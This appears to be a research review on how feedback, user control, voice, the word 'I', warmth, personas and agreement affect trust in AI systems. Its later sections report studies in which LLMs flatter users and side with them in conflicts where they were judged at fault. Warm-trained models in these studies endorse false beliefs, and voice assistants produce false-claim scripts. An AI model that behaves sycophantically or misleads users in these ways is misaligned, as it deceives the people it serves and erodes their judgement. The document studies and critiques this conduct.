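People trust a team leader more when the leader considers their input, and less when the leader ignores it. Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to respond similarly to a system they corrected, so they varied whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. But people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who made none, whether or not it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes they have to spend time fixing, but approve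 right answers quickly and forget them.

The experiment shows the combined effect of fixing mistakes and believing that the system learns from the fixes. It doesn't show the effect of asking only for a verdict, as chatbots do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because the comparison group also gave a verdict on every photograph.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the effect of fixing a system's mistakes from the effect of believing that it learns. They kept the system's accuracy at 80% and added two groups. One fixed mistakes without being told that the system would learn, and the other only judged whether the system was right but thought that it would learn. Believing that the system learned made no significant difference. People who fixed mistakes were more likely to think that the system had got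 worse.

According to the abstract, giving feedback also lowered trust and perceived accuracy. That was true in the 2020 study, but in this experiment the difference in trust was not significant and the difference in perceived accuracy narrowly missed significance. This experiment also reused two of its four groups from that study, so it wasn't an independent replication. The evidence that giving feedback lowers trust therefore comes mainly from one experiment.

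Honeycutt and colleagues then ran two experiments with a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had most influenced each decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the system's decisions and rated its words, and some also chose better words themselves. Giving feedback did not significantly change trust or estimates of accuracy among either the 144 online workers or the 94 students. In both experiments, people thought the system was improving, though its accuracy stayed at 80%.

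### Giving users a little control

Letting people change a system's output can also make them more willing to use it. Psychologists have found that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. This is known as algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to reduce it.

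The researchers asked 288 people to predict how well 20 real high-school students had done on a maths test, from nine facts about each student. Participants could use a statistical model's predictions or rely entirely on their own, and they earned more for accurate predictions. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to take its predictions as they were. That rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions.

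In a second study with 816 people, the amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. When they couldn't adjust the model's predictions, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Those who chose the model didn't use all the control they had. People who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles moved the predictions by 5 on average, and those who could adjust by up to 2 moved them by 1.3.

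In both studies, people who had some control made more accurate predictions and earned more. They did better because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than they were, not because they improved its predictions. In earlier research, people often made an algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them. Giving people a little control therefore has much the same effect as making them more willing to accept advice, and it helps only if the system is more accurate than its users.

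In both of these studies, people chose before they had tried the model. In a third study, with 818 people, Dietvorst and colleagues first had everyone make ten predictions by an assigned method and told them how they had done. Those who could adjust the model's predictions were more satisfied, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose to use it again.

### Why did corrections and control have different effects?

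Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the feedback is. A face is either in the photograph or not, so people who correct the boxes are fixing a faulty system's mistakes. But the best five words to explain a decision are partly a matter of opinion, so people who choose them are bringing the system closer to their own way of thinking. Honeycutt and colleagues also count the feedback in Dietvorst and colleagues' study as subjective.

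That is hard to accept, because a student's test result is a fact, even if the participants didn't know it when they made their adjustments. A better explanation may be that people correcting the face detector could see that it was wrong, so each correction reminded them of a definite failure. People adjusting a prediction could only suspect that it was wrong, so they could feel that they had prevented a possible failure.

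Two other differences could matter as much. Dietvorst's participants could choose whether to change predictions that determined their pay. Honeycutt's participants had to fix every mistake and were promised only a better system in return. The text experiments don't show which of these explanations is right either, because they changed the task, the kind of error and the amount of explanation all at once. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity on its own.

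None of these systems was an LLM, and a chatbot combines features of both situations. As with the face detector, someone who tells a chatbot that it has the wrong date has seen a definite error and has to make the effort to point it out. But they choose to do so, and may get a better answer immediately. Researchers can't tell from logs of real conversations which of these matters more, because users who correct a chatbot have already noticed a mistake, which would lower their trust anyway. They would need to plant the same visible errors for everyone, and randomly decide who can correct them and whether the chatbot then improves its answer.

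The face detector study also shows that a fall in trust isn't necessarily an improvement. The people who made corrections had seen the same number of errors as the others, so their lower estimates of accuracy came from making corrections, not from better information about the system.

### Questions that make people reason

An AI asks clarifying questions and requests feedback to collect information, whereas a reasoning question is meant to help the user think. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this idea with 204 people, who judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. Some had no help, some saw an AI's verdict with an ordinary explanation, and others saw the explanation turned into a question about whether the reason given supports the conclusion. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), which reviews research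 on explanations and causality, places the method in the Socratic tradition of teaching through questions.

One invented example is the statement "Crime fell after the city put up cameras, so cameras prevent crime." In an ordinary explanation, the AI would tell the user that the statement is invalid because crime might have fallen for another reason. In a reasoning question, it would ask, "If crime fell after the cameras went up, does it follow that the cameras caused it?" Both point to the same weakness, but the question leaves the user to decide whether it is a problem.

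People who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who got explanations or no help. They had to work out the answer themselves, whereas the AI that gave explanations was always right, so anyone who simply followed it would have made no mistakes. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that the questions made people want to check more sources before making up their minds. Zheng's participants felt less need to check after clarifying questions, so the two kinds of question seem to have opposite effects on checking.

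People who got questions may have judged flawed statements better only because they became more suspicious of every statement, since a question like "Does it follow?" suggests that it doesn't. That suspicion could also explain why they wanted to check more sources. As with Liao and Sundar's checking buttons, researchers also need to know whether they accepted as many valid statements as everyone else.

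It also matters that the AI was always right, which let its questions point to the real flaw. An LLM that misjudges a sound argument as flawed could ask an equally reasonable-sounding question and talk the user out of a correct belief. The user might find this harder to resist than a wrong explanation, because they would feel they had reached the conclusion themselves. On the other hand, a question makes no claim for the user to accept on the AI's authority. An experiment with planted errors, like those on explanations, could show which effect is stronger.

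*Questions* (2025) proposes a "reflection machine" that would ask people about a decision they are about to make, including about the machine's own recommendation. It sorts these questions into types, based on Socratic questioning and research on explainable AI, and presents them as a way to support the human oversight that the European AI Act requires. The paper describes a design and gives no evidence that it works.

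Zheng and colleagues suggest that after an assistant has asked a clarifying question about preferences and recommended a plan, it could ask a reasoning question that prompts the user to compare the plan with their requirements. In the lock task, it might ask whether the lock will arrive in time. The study's results suggest that such a question would be most useful about the parts of a plan that the user and the assistant have already discussed. The study did not test this idea, and answering the question would take some of the time that users save by not checking.

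## Does a voice, or the word "I", make an AI seem more accurate?

Explanations and questions change what an AI tells people or asks of them. A voice or the word "I" can make an AI seem more human without changing either. If people then rate its answers as more accurate, they are responding to something unrelated to accuracy.

### Twenty questions, with and without a voice

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested the effects of a voice and the word "I" separately with 2,165 American adults. Each participant clicked a button to ask what looked like an LLM 20 preset questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. One question was about the usual dose of an antibiotic, and another was about how much salt is in a dash.

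Everyone saw the same answers as text, and half of the participants also heard a computer-generated female voice read them aloud. Half of each group saw answers that began "Here's what I found", and the other half saw "Here's what the system found". Participants rated each answer as they went, and the system as a whole at the end.

| What people rated | Effect of adding a voice | Effect of "I" instead of "the system" |
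|---|---|---|
| How accurate the answer was | Higher | None overall; higher for medication, lower for careers |
| How risky it would be if the answer were wrong | None | None overall; lower for medication, higher for careers |
| Whether they would check it elsewhere | None | None |
| How human the system seemed | Higher | None |
| How trustworthy the system was | None | None |

"None" here means no statistically significant effect. The voice raised the score for seeming human by about 0.7 points on a scale from 5 to 25. Its effect on perceived accuracy was also small. The published model implies that, for a typical participant, the voice raised the chance of calling an answer "completely accurate" from about 33% to 38%. The difference in perceived accuracy between careers, the highest-rated topic, and medication, the lowest, was over three times as large as the voice's effect.

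The accuracy result is probably less certain than it looks. The standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty, is 0.004 for the voice's effect on accuracy ratings, but 0.03 and 0.04 for its effects on risk and checking ratings. The same people gave all three ratings, and the variation between them suggests that the standard error for accuracy should be about 0.035. Statistical software can produce standard errors that are too small when it fails to fit a model properly. With a standard error of 0.035, the voice's effect on accuracy ratings would still be statistically significant (p-value about 0.006).

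People rated the answers as more accurate but the system as no more trustworthy. This may be because they rated accuracy 20 times and trustworthiness only once, on a five-point scale, so a small effect on trustworthiness would have been harder to detect. People who thought the system more human did rate it as more trustworthy, but one of the five items in the score for seeming human was a rating of the system's competence, so the two measures partly overlap.

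Cohn and colleagues' experiment shows that a voice can make answers seem slightly more accurate even when people can reread them, which Anderl's participants could not do with the voice assistant. The experiment can't show whether a voice makes errors harder to spot, because it did not vary whether the answers were right. Participants also did not have to act on any of the answers.

### What did "I" change?

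Using "I" had no overall effect on how accurate answers seemed, but it made medication answers seem slightly more accurate and career answers slightly less so. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" might make a system sound like an expert when it gives detailed facts about a drug, but like someone with an opinion when it discusses careers. They call the medication explanation speculative, and they had not predicted either result.

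The effects were tiny. For medication, "I" raised the chance of a "completely accurate" rating by about two percentage points. The doubt about standard errors applies here too. The risk ratings, whose standard errors look normal, show a matching pattern. When the system said "I", people thought getting wrong information was less risky for medication and riskier for careers. But each topic had only four questions, so the pattern could depend on the particular answers.

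Changing a single word in a repeated opening phrase is also a weak test of whether "I" matters. Participants may have stopped reading the phrase after the first few answers, as Cohn and colleagues acknowledge, whereas the voice lasted for the whole answer. Chatbots also say "I think" or "I'm not sure", which express a degree of confidence as well as imply a self. The experiment gives no reason to expect that replacing "I" with "the system" would make people much more careful, but it didn't test those other uses.

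### Spoken forecasts

It is easier to tell whether a voice helps or harms people when their decisions have a right answer. In *From Delays to Densities*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine running a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $3,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above one in three. Participants made 12 such decisions from temperature forecasts and earned a small bonus for the money they had left.

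In the first experiment, each of the 109 participants heard the forecasts, read them or saw them as charts. People trusted the spoken forecasts most, rating them 9% to 17% higher than the written ones for clarity, accuracy and usefulness. But those who heard the forecasts made riskier decisions than those who saw charts, more often leaving the road unsalted when a freeze was likely. Those who read the forecasts fell in between.

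In a second experiment with 396 people, speech again led to more trust than charts (p = 0.043), but not to riskier decisions.

In a third experiment by the same researchers, with 218 people and six synthetic voices, speech led to worse decisions but did not significantly raise trust, which is nearly the reverse of the second result (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024, *Voicing Uncertainty*). Average trust was 6.7 out of 10 for speech, 6.3 for text and 6.1 for charts. People who heard the forecast more often failed to salt when they should have, and more often salted when they didn't need to. Errors in both directions suggest that they understood the forecast less well, and were not just more willing to take risks.

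Yet they were slightly more confident that they had decided correctly than people who read the same words (85.5% against 82.4%, p = 0.031), even though the readers made better decisions.

The three experiments make it plausible that people use spoken information less well than written information without noticing, but neither the extra trust nor the worse decisions appeared every time. The tests of decision quality also seem to treat each person's 12 decisions as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Participants heard recorded forecasts, so they could not ask follow-up questions as they could with a voice assistant.

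The voice's sex, pitch and speed made no difference to trust or decisions in the third experiment, though people were slightly more confident in their decisions after hearing higher-pitched voices. In an exploratory comparison, people gave forecasts lower trust ratings when they were spoken in Indian and Kenyan accents than in British and American ones. The researchers say this needs further study. If the finding is confirmed, a company could change people's trust in an assistant by changing its accent, without affecting its accuracy.

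### Enjoyment and security

A humanlike voice may also affect whether people think an assistant is safe to use. According to the University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, people enjoy an assistant more when its voice has humanlike qualities, and this enjoyment makes them perceive less security risk and feel less inclined to stop using it. Enjoyment isn't evidence of how well a company protects recordings, so it would be a poor basis for judging security.

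As with social presence, the link between enjoyment and perceived risk may not be causal, because people who worry less about security may enjoy voice assistants more in the first place.

The device can also affect how concerned people are about security. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo gave 180 people a scenario in which an assistant recommended something through a smart speaker, by voice on a phone or by text on a phone. Those with the smart speaker were the most concerned about security. Perhaps a microphone in the living room reminds people that the device is listening, which could outweigh the appeal of its voice.

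*How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (Schmitt, 2025) draws on a review of earlier research and real-world examples to argue more broadly that the more lifelike a voice is, the more people overestimate what the system can do. Cohn's experiment offers only limited support for this claim because it compared one synthetic voice with silence, not more lifelike voices with less lifelike ones. Klein and Utz surveyed everyday users and found no support for it, as there was no sign that speaking to an AI made it seem more intelligent and therefore more credible.

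### Why are spoken answers hard to check?

A listener who wants to check the second sentence of an answer has to remember it while the third is playing, but a reader can look back. Stokes and colleagues suggest that this load on memory may explain the worse decisions in their third experiment, where only 12 people wrote down the numbers they heard.

Letting people replay a spoken answer doesn't solve the problem if they listen only once, as they did in 69% to 79% of trials in the three forecast experiments, even though they could replay the recording as often as they liked and had money at stake. Replaying is slow because a listener can't skim. In the third experiment, the forecast took about 30 seconds to play, and people spent an average of 51 seconds on each decision with speech and 36 seconds with text.

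Blind people often have no written or visual version of a spoken answer to refer to. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) describes earlier research in which blind and low-vision people who believed a recognition tool were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. To check a spoken answer, they might try the tool on something familiar, use another sense, ask a sighted person or run a second device, but by then they can no longer hear the answer itself.

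Sources helped Kim's participants reject wrong answers, but sources are harder to use in speech. A voice assistant without a screen can name a newspaper, but it can't give the listener a link to open. Most of Kim's participants ignored the links even when they could see them, so few people are likely to look up a source they have only heard mentioned.

Tone of voice is another possible problem. When people answer trivia questions aloud, they tend to speak faster and end on a falling pitch when they are sure of the answer. Listeners pick up on these cues, and research reviewed by Stokes and colleagues has found that they also respond to them in synthetic speech. The cues are a reasonable guide to how sure a human speaker is, but if a synthetic voice reads every answer in the same assured tone, listeners can't tell from the tone which answers are likely to be wrong.

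In Stokes and colleagues' second experiment, making the voice hesitate when the information was uncertain did not significantly change people's decisions, their confidence or their trust. The hesitant speech included pauses, a slower pace, words like "might" and, in one version, the rising pitch of a question.

That doesn't prove that tone has no effect. The changes were subtle, and some may have worked against each other, because the researchers also lowered the pitch of key words, which made speakers sound more confident in several earlier studies. The forecasts also gave the range of likely temperatures, so people had better information about the uncertainty than the voice could provide. Listeners have much less information about the uncertainty when an assistant gives a single date or dose.

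People's responses to spoken answers are harder to study than their responses to written ones. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search*, note that researchers can track people's eyes as they use search results on a screen, but have no equally precise way to study listening. This means they can't see which sentence a listener doubted in the way they can see which one a reader went back to.

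### Are voice assistants as accurate as text ones?

In the comparisons so far, people heard or read the same words. In real products, a voice assistant may also give different answers from a text chatbot, and its answers may be worse.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested three voice assistants on 20 such claims. For each claim, the testers asked a neutral question, asked a leading question and requested a script that presented the claim as true. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, report that ChatGPT Voice repeated the false claim in 13 of 60 attempts, Gemini Live in 14 and Amazon's Alexa+ in none.

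ChatGPT and Gemini complied with about half of the requests for a false script, which accounts for most of their failures. Across the other 40 attempts, each repeated a false claim only three to five times. The headline figures are therefore better evidence of how people could misuse these assistants than of how often the assistants mislead someone who asks a sincere question.

The test counted a refusal to answer as a success, so an assistant that refused every question would also have got Alexa's perfect score. Alexa+ did often explain why a claim was false, however. The more important limitation is that NewsGuard did not put the same requests to text chatbots, so its audit can't show whether voice makes an AI less accurate.

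Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared text and voice in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, using 2,931 questions that they adapted for speech. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Factual questions | Competition maths | Average over five kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (text) | 48.3 | 74.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o (text) | 37.5 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
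| GPT-realtime (voice) | 27.4 | 6.1 | 11.3 |

The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime is very large, but GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, while a voice model has to start speaking almost at once and can't take back what it has said. GPT-4o, a text model that doesn't reason at length, did only slightly better at maths than the voice model, so most of the gap in maths seems to come from the lack of time to reason. GPT-4o and GPT-5 could also search the web and GPT-realtime could not, which may explain part of the gap on factual questions.

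The voice models' errors were not easy to hear, either. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-realtime and Google's equivalent were less likely than other systems to stop without a final answer. The two voice models tended to carry on fluently when their reasoning had gone wrong.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in customer-service tasks, with simulated customers phoning to change a flight or return a purchase. On a clear line, voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% of the tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text, though they nearly matched text models that don't reason at length. With background noise, interruptions and varied accents, they completed 26% to 38%. Accents hardly affected Google's system but badly affected xAI's, so some people may get a less reliable assistant because of how they speak.

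To isolate the effect of speech, researchers need to give one model the same question in both forms. Several have done so:

- *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) tested four publicly available models of different designs, and all of them did worse with spoken questions than with transcripts of the same questions.
- *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found the same for another four models. The size of the gap depended on the task, and in one model most of it came from puzzles about who is lying.
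- *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports an overall score of 90.1 with typed input and 84.1 with spoken input for a single model.

*S³-Bench* (2026) compared speech models with the text models they were built from. Nearly all of the speech models did worse on scientific questions, mostly by more than 5%.

Part of the difference may come from the way people talk. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, rewrote written questions as people might say them aloud and compared these with questions containing typing errors. On arithmetic and programming, the spoken style lowered five small models' scores by 6 to 7 percentage points more than the typing errors did. On multiple-choice questions there was no difference.

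A model whose knowledge has been corrected can also still get spoken questions wrong. *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields* (2026) describes models that give an updated fact when someone types the question but not when someone asks it aloud. Challenging a spoken answer may also be a poor way to check it, because in *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), misleading objections swayed models most when both the question and the objection were spoken.

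These comparisons mostly cover small or openly available models, and they vary the form of the question, not whether the answer is text or speech. Commercial systems have also improved quickly. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), Gemini-3.8 scored between 87.5% and 90.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-realtime scored 13% on questions from the same set in Lin's test. The two tests differed in other ways, but the 2025 figures are a poor guide to the best voice models now. *μ-Bench* (2026) lists GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 among current voice systems, all newer than those Ray and colleagues tested.

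There is therefore good evidence that spoken questions make many research models somewhat less accurate, but only limited evidence about the assistants most people use. A direct test would put the same everyday questions to the text and voice versions of one current assistant and compare the answers. Until someone does that, people who have learned from typing how far to trust a chatbot can't assume that a voice version with the same name is as reliable.

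## Does a warm or personal AI lead people to trust it too much?

A voice is only one way to make an AI seem more human or more personal. Others include:

- a warm tone, with friendly phrases, praise or emojis
- a human name and face
- a distinct personality, such as lively or reserved
- tailoring, which means fitting answers to the user's job or interests
- agreement, which means taking the user's side

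Products often combine several of these, as PenPal's talking pencil did, but these may not all affect trust in the same way. Agreement is a special case because it changes the content of an answer as well as its style. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI agrees with users or flatters them too much.

These cues are worrying because people tend to assume that someone friendly means well, and a company can make a chatbot friendly by adding a line to its instructions, even if it is often wrong. Many people also bring personal problems to chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, cite surveys in which 30% of teenagers said they talk to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and nearly half of people under 30 said they had asked AI for relationship advice.

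### Warmth and competence

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of warmth and competence on trust. The 115 participants (average age 21) each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions to set its warmth and competence separately at minimal, medium or maximal. Each of the 58 tried all nine combinations and rated each one out of 7. The table shows how much the average ratings rose.

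| Change in the chatbot | Trust | Usefulness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, minimal to medium | 0.54 | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| Warmth, minimal to maximal | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.31 |
| Competence, minimal to medium | 1.97 | 2.56 | No significant effect |
| Competence, minimal to maximal | 2.31 | 3.02 | No significant effect |

Competence affected trust about four times as much as warmth did. This is only partly reassuring, because the least competent version was bad in ways that people could notice, and most errors by current LLMs are much less obvious. Warmth raised trust by a similar amount at every level of competence, including the lowest (p = 0.90 for a difference). Both effects may be smaller outside the experiment, because people who try nine versions in a row notice differences that someone using a single chatbot would not.

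The other 57 participants tried chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood the user's feelings, but not when it seemed to share them. Similarly, Colombatto and colleagues found that people followed ChatGPT's advice more if they thought it was intelligent, but not if they thought it had emotions.

### A name, a face and a personality

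Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested three human-like cues separately. They had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser was called David or a code such as "bot#156", was shown with a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, and used a friendly, chatty style or a machine-like one.

On a 7-point scale, the chatty style made the adviser seem more human by 0.29 points and the photograph by 0.20, while the name made no difference. None of the three cues significantly changed how competent people thought the adviser was (cognitive trust) or how much they felt it cared (affective trust).

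The paper's abstract, however, states that anthropomorphism makes an investment seem less risky by increasing both kinds of trust. That claim comes from correlations between ratings that people gave at the same time. People who found the adviser more human trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust, but some people may give higher ratings to everything. Affective trust also correlated with slightly higher perceived risk, not lower.

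Even if seeming human does increase trust, the cues were too weak to have much effect. The correlation implies that the chatty style would have raised affective trust by only about 0.12 points out of 7, which an experiment of this size could miss.

Part of the correlation may also come from perceived intelligence. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a post with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant summarised the post for all of them, and for some it also labelled the topic and checked facts. Half also saw a short explanation of the assistant's output.

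People who saw three functions noticed that the assistant could do more, but they did not rate it as significantly more intelligent, human or trustworthy. The explanation also did not reliably make it seem more intelligent.

Participants who thought the assistant more intelligent also tended to see it as more human, able, honest and well-meaning. Among people who thought it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human still thought it more well-meaning, but not reliably more able or honest. These are correlations, but they suggest that seeming human mainly makes an AI seem better-intentioned.

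Larger reviews report more positive results for human-like design. Mao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 65 articles, which found that trust in AI was associated with anthropomorphism and the system's performance, among other factors. Reani and colleagues cite another, on human–robot interaction, which found that anthropomorphism robustly increased trust. A robot's body and face are more noticeable than a chatbot's name, so the results for robots may not apply to chatbots.

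There is less evidence about personality. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality while they discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project, and they reported greater trust in it. All of them had the sliders, so the extra trust could have come from the personality they chose, having some control, or getting used to the chatbot. Dietvorst and colleagues found that even a little control made people more willing to use a statistical model. One of the eight sliders set how subservient the chatbot was, so users of a product with such sliders could choose an AI that rarely contradicts them.

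### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

A warm chatbot may be less accurate than a neutral one, according to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The final version, published in Nature in April 2026, has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Trusting a warm chatbot slightly more would do little harm if it were as accurate as a neutral one.

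The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had an LLM rewrite the replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained five LLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama, on the rewritten replies. Then they asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

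The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often on all four kinds of question. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points for trivia to 8.6 for medicine and averaged 7.4, which is below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The table shows that the gap between the warm and original models was wider in some kinds of conversation.

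| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |
| The question and an expression of admiration for the model | 5.2 |

In the paper's main example, a user writes that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and tells them they are right.

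Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so warmth itself probably caused most of the warm models' extra errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

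The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one did worse on general knowledge. A company that ran only those tests could miss the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns warmth from human writing also learns to avoid contradicting people.

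These results do not show that every warm model has to be less accurate. All five models date from 2024, and the researchers used a simple training method that rewarded only the warm style. Companies can train a model for both warmth and accuracy, for example by including conversations in which someone disagrees kindly, but Ibrahim and colleagues say how well this works is not yet known.

They also did not measure whether anyone trusted the warm models more. If people do trust them more, their trust rises as accuracy falls, which is the opposite of calibration. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), in which people trusted an extroverted LLM adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse.

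### Agreement and flattery

Users can look up the answer if a chatbot agrees with them that the Earth is flat, but its opinion of their own behaviour is harder to check. Cheng and colleagues gave LLMs 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models answered that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

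Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read an AI's reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

| Effect of a sycophantic AI | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
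|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (out of 7) | 2.04 higher | 1.04 higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (out of 7) | 1.45 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Rated quality of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

In both experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment with imagined conflicts also varied whether the AI sounded human or machine-like, and an AI that took people's side swayed them in either style.

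It is less clear whether agreement raised trust or criticism lowered it. In the non-sycophantic replies to the imagined conflicts, the AI told people they were in the wrong, and they may have trusted it less for that. Comparing both kinds of reply with one that took no side would help to separate the two explanations.

It can also be reasonable to trust an adviser who agrees with you, because if you honestly believe you behaved well, you will see agreement as a sign of good judgement. But the researchers had set these chatbots to agree, so their agreement was no evidence about who was right. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, so it is hard to say how many people the chatbots misled.

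Agreement also seems to raise trust outside personal disputes. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people trusted an assistant more when it shared their opinions (cited in Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, *Personalized to Persuade*, 2026).

Sycophancy can therefore be good for business, and a company that trains its models on users' ratings may increase it without meaning to. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns that it had made the model more sycophantic.

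### The plainest assistant persuaded people most

An experiment by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang provides the best evidence that warmth and tailoring don't make people trust an AI too much. They asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should approve a budget to cover the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants first decided after reading an assessment by experts who recommended the budget. They decided again after talking to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

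Everyone heard the same arguments, but the assistant's style varied. The warm version praised the user's questions and added emojis. The tailored version mentioned the user's job, studies or hobbies and used them in analogies to explain its points.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (out of 100) | Switched to rejecting the budget, among those who had approved it |
|---|---|---|
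| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The neutral, untailored assistant reduced users' confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made it significantly less persuasive (p = 0.022 and p = 0.025). The assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored one (p = 0.285).

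Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, and that the analogies may have diluted its arguments. None of these ideas explains why the two cues did better together than apart. They suggest that personal references fit a warm style and clash with a neutral one, but they did not test this. The experiment needs repeating before anyone concludes that warmth or tailoring makes an AI less persuasive.

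There is no sign that either cue changed people's decisions, and neither significantly changed trust. Among those who had first approved the budget, 57% switched after talking to a warm assistant and 57% after talking to a neutral one. With 291 people in this comparison, though, the true difference could be up to about 11 percentage points in either direction.

Yazan and colleagues also conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI than to an expert, but their evidence for this is weaker. The assistant always had the last word, and nobody heard the same counterarguments from a human, so people may have changed their minds because of the arguments themselves or their order. Neither side was right or wrong about Harborview, so switching sides was not an error, and the experiment could not measure over-reliance.

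Research on whether tailoring makes political messages more persuasive has produced mixed results. According to Yazan and colleagues, tailoring to voters' political preferences looked like the most effective strategy in three experiments reported in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), but a fourth experiment added a group who talked to an untailored chatbot and found no significant difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which had 77,000 participants, also found tailoring ineffective. In a third study, however, GPT-4 with personal information about its audience was more persuasive than humans on a wide range of political topics.

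Earlier studies of product recommendations and healthcare found that personalisation increased trust. In these settings, personalisation can change what the system recommends as well as how it explains the recommendation. A patient has good reason to prefer advice that takes their medical history into account. An analogy from the patient's hobby may make the advice easier to understand, but it doesn't make the advice more likely to be right.

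### Warmth and wrong answers

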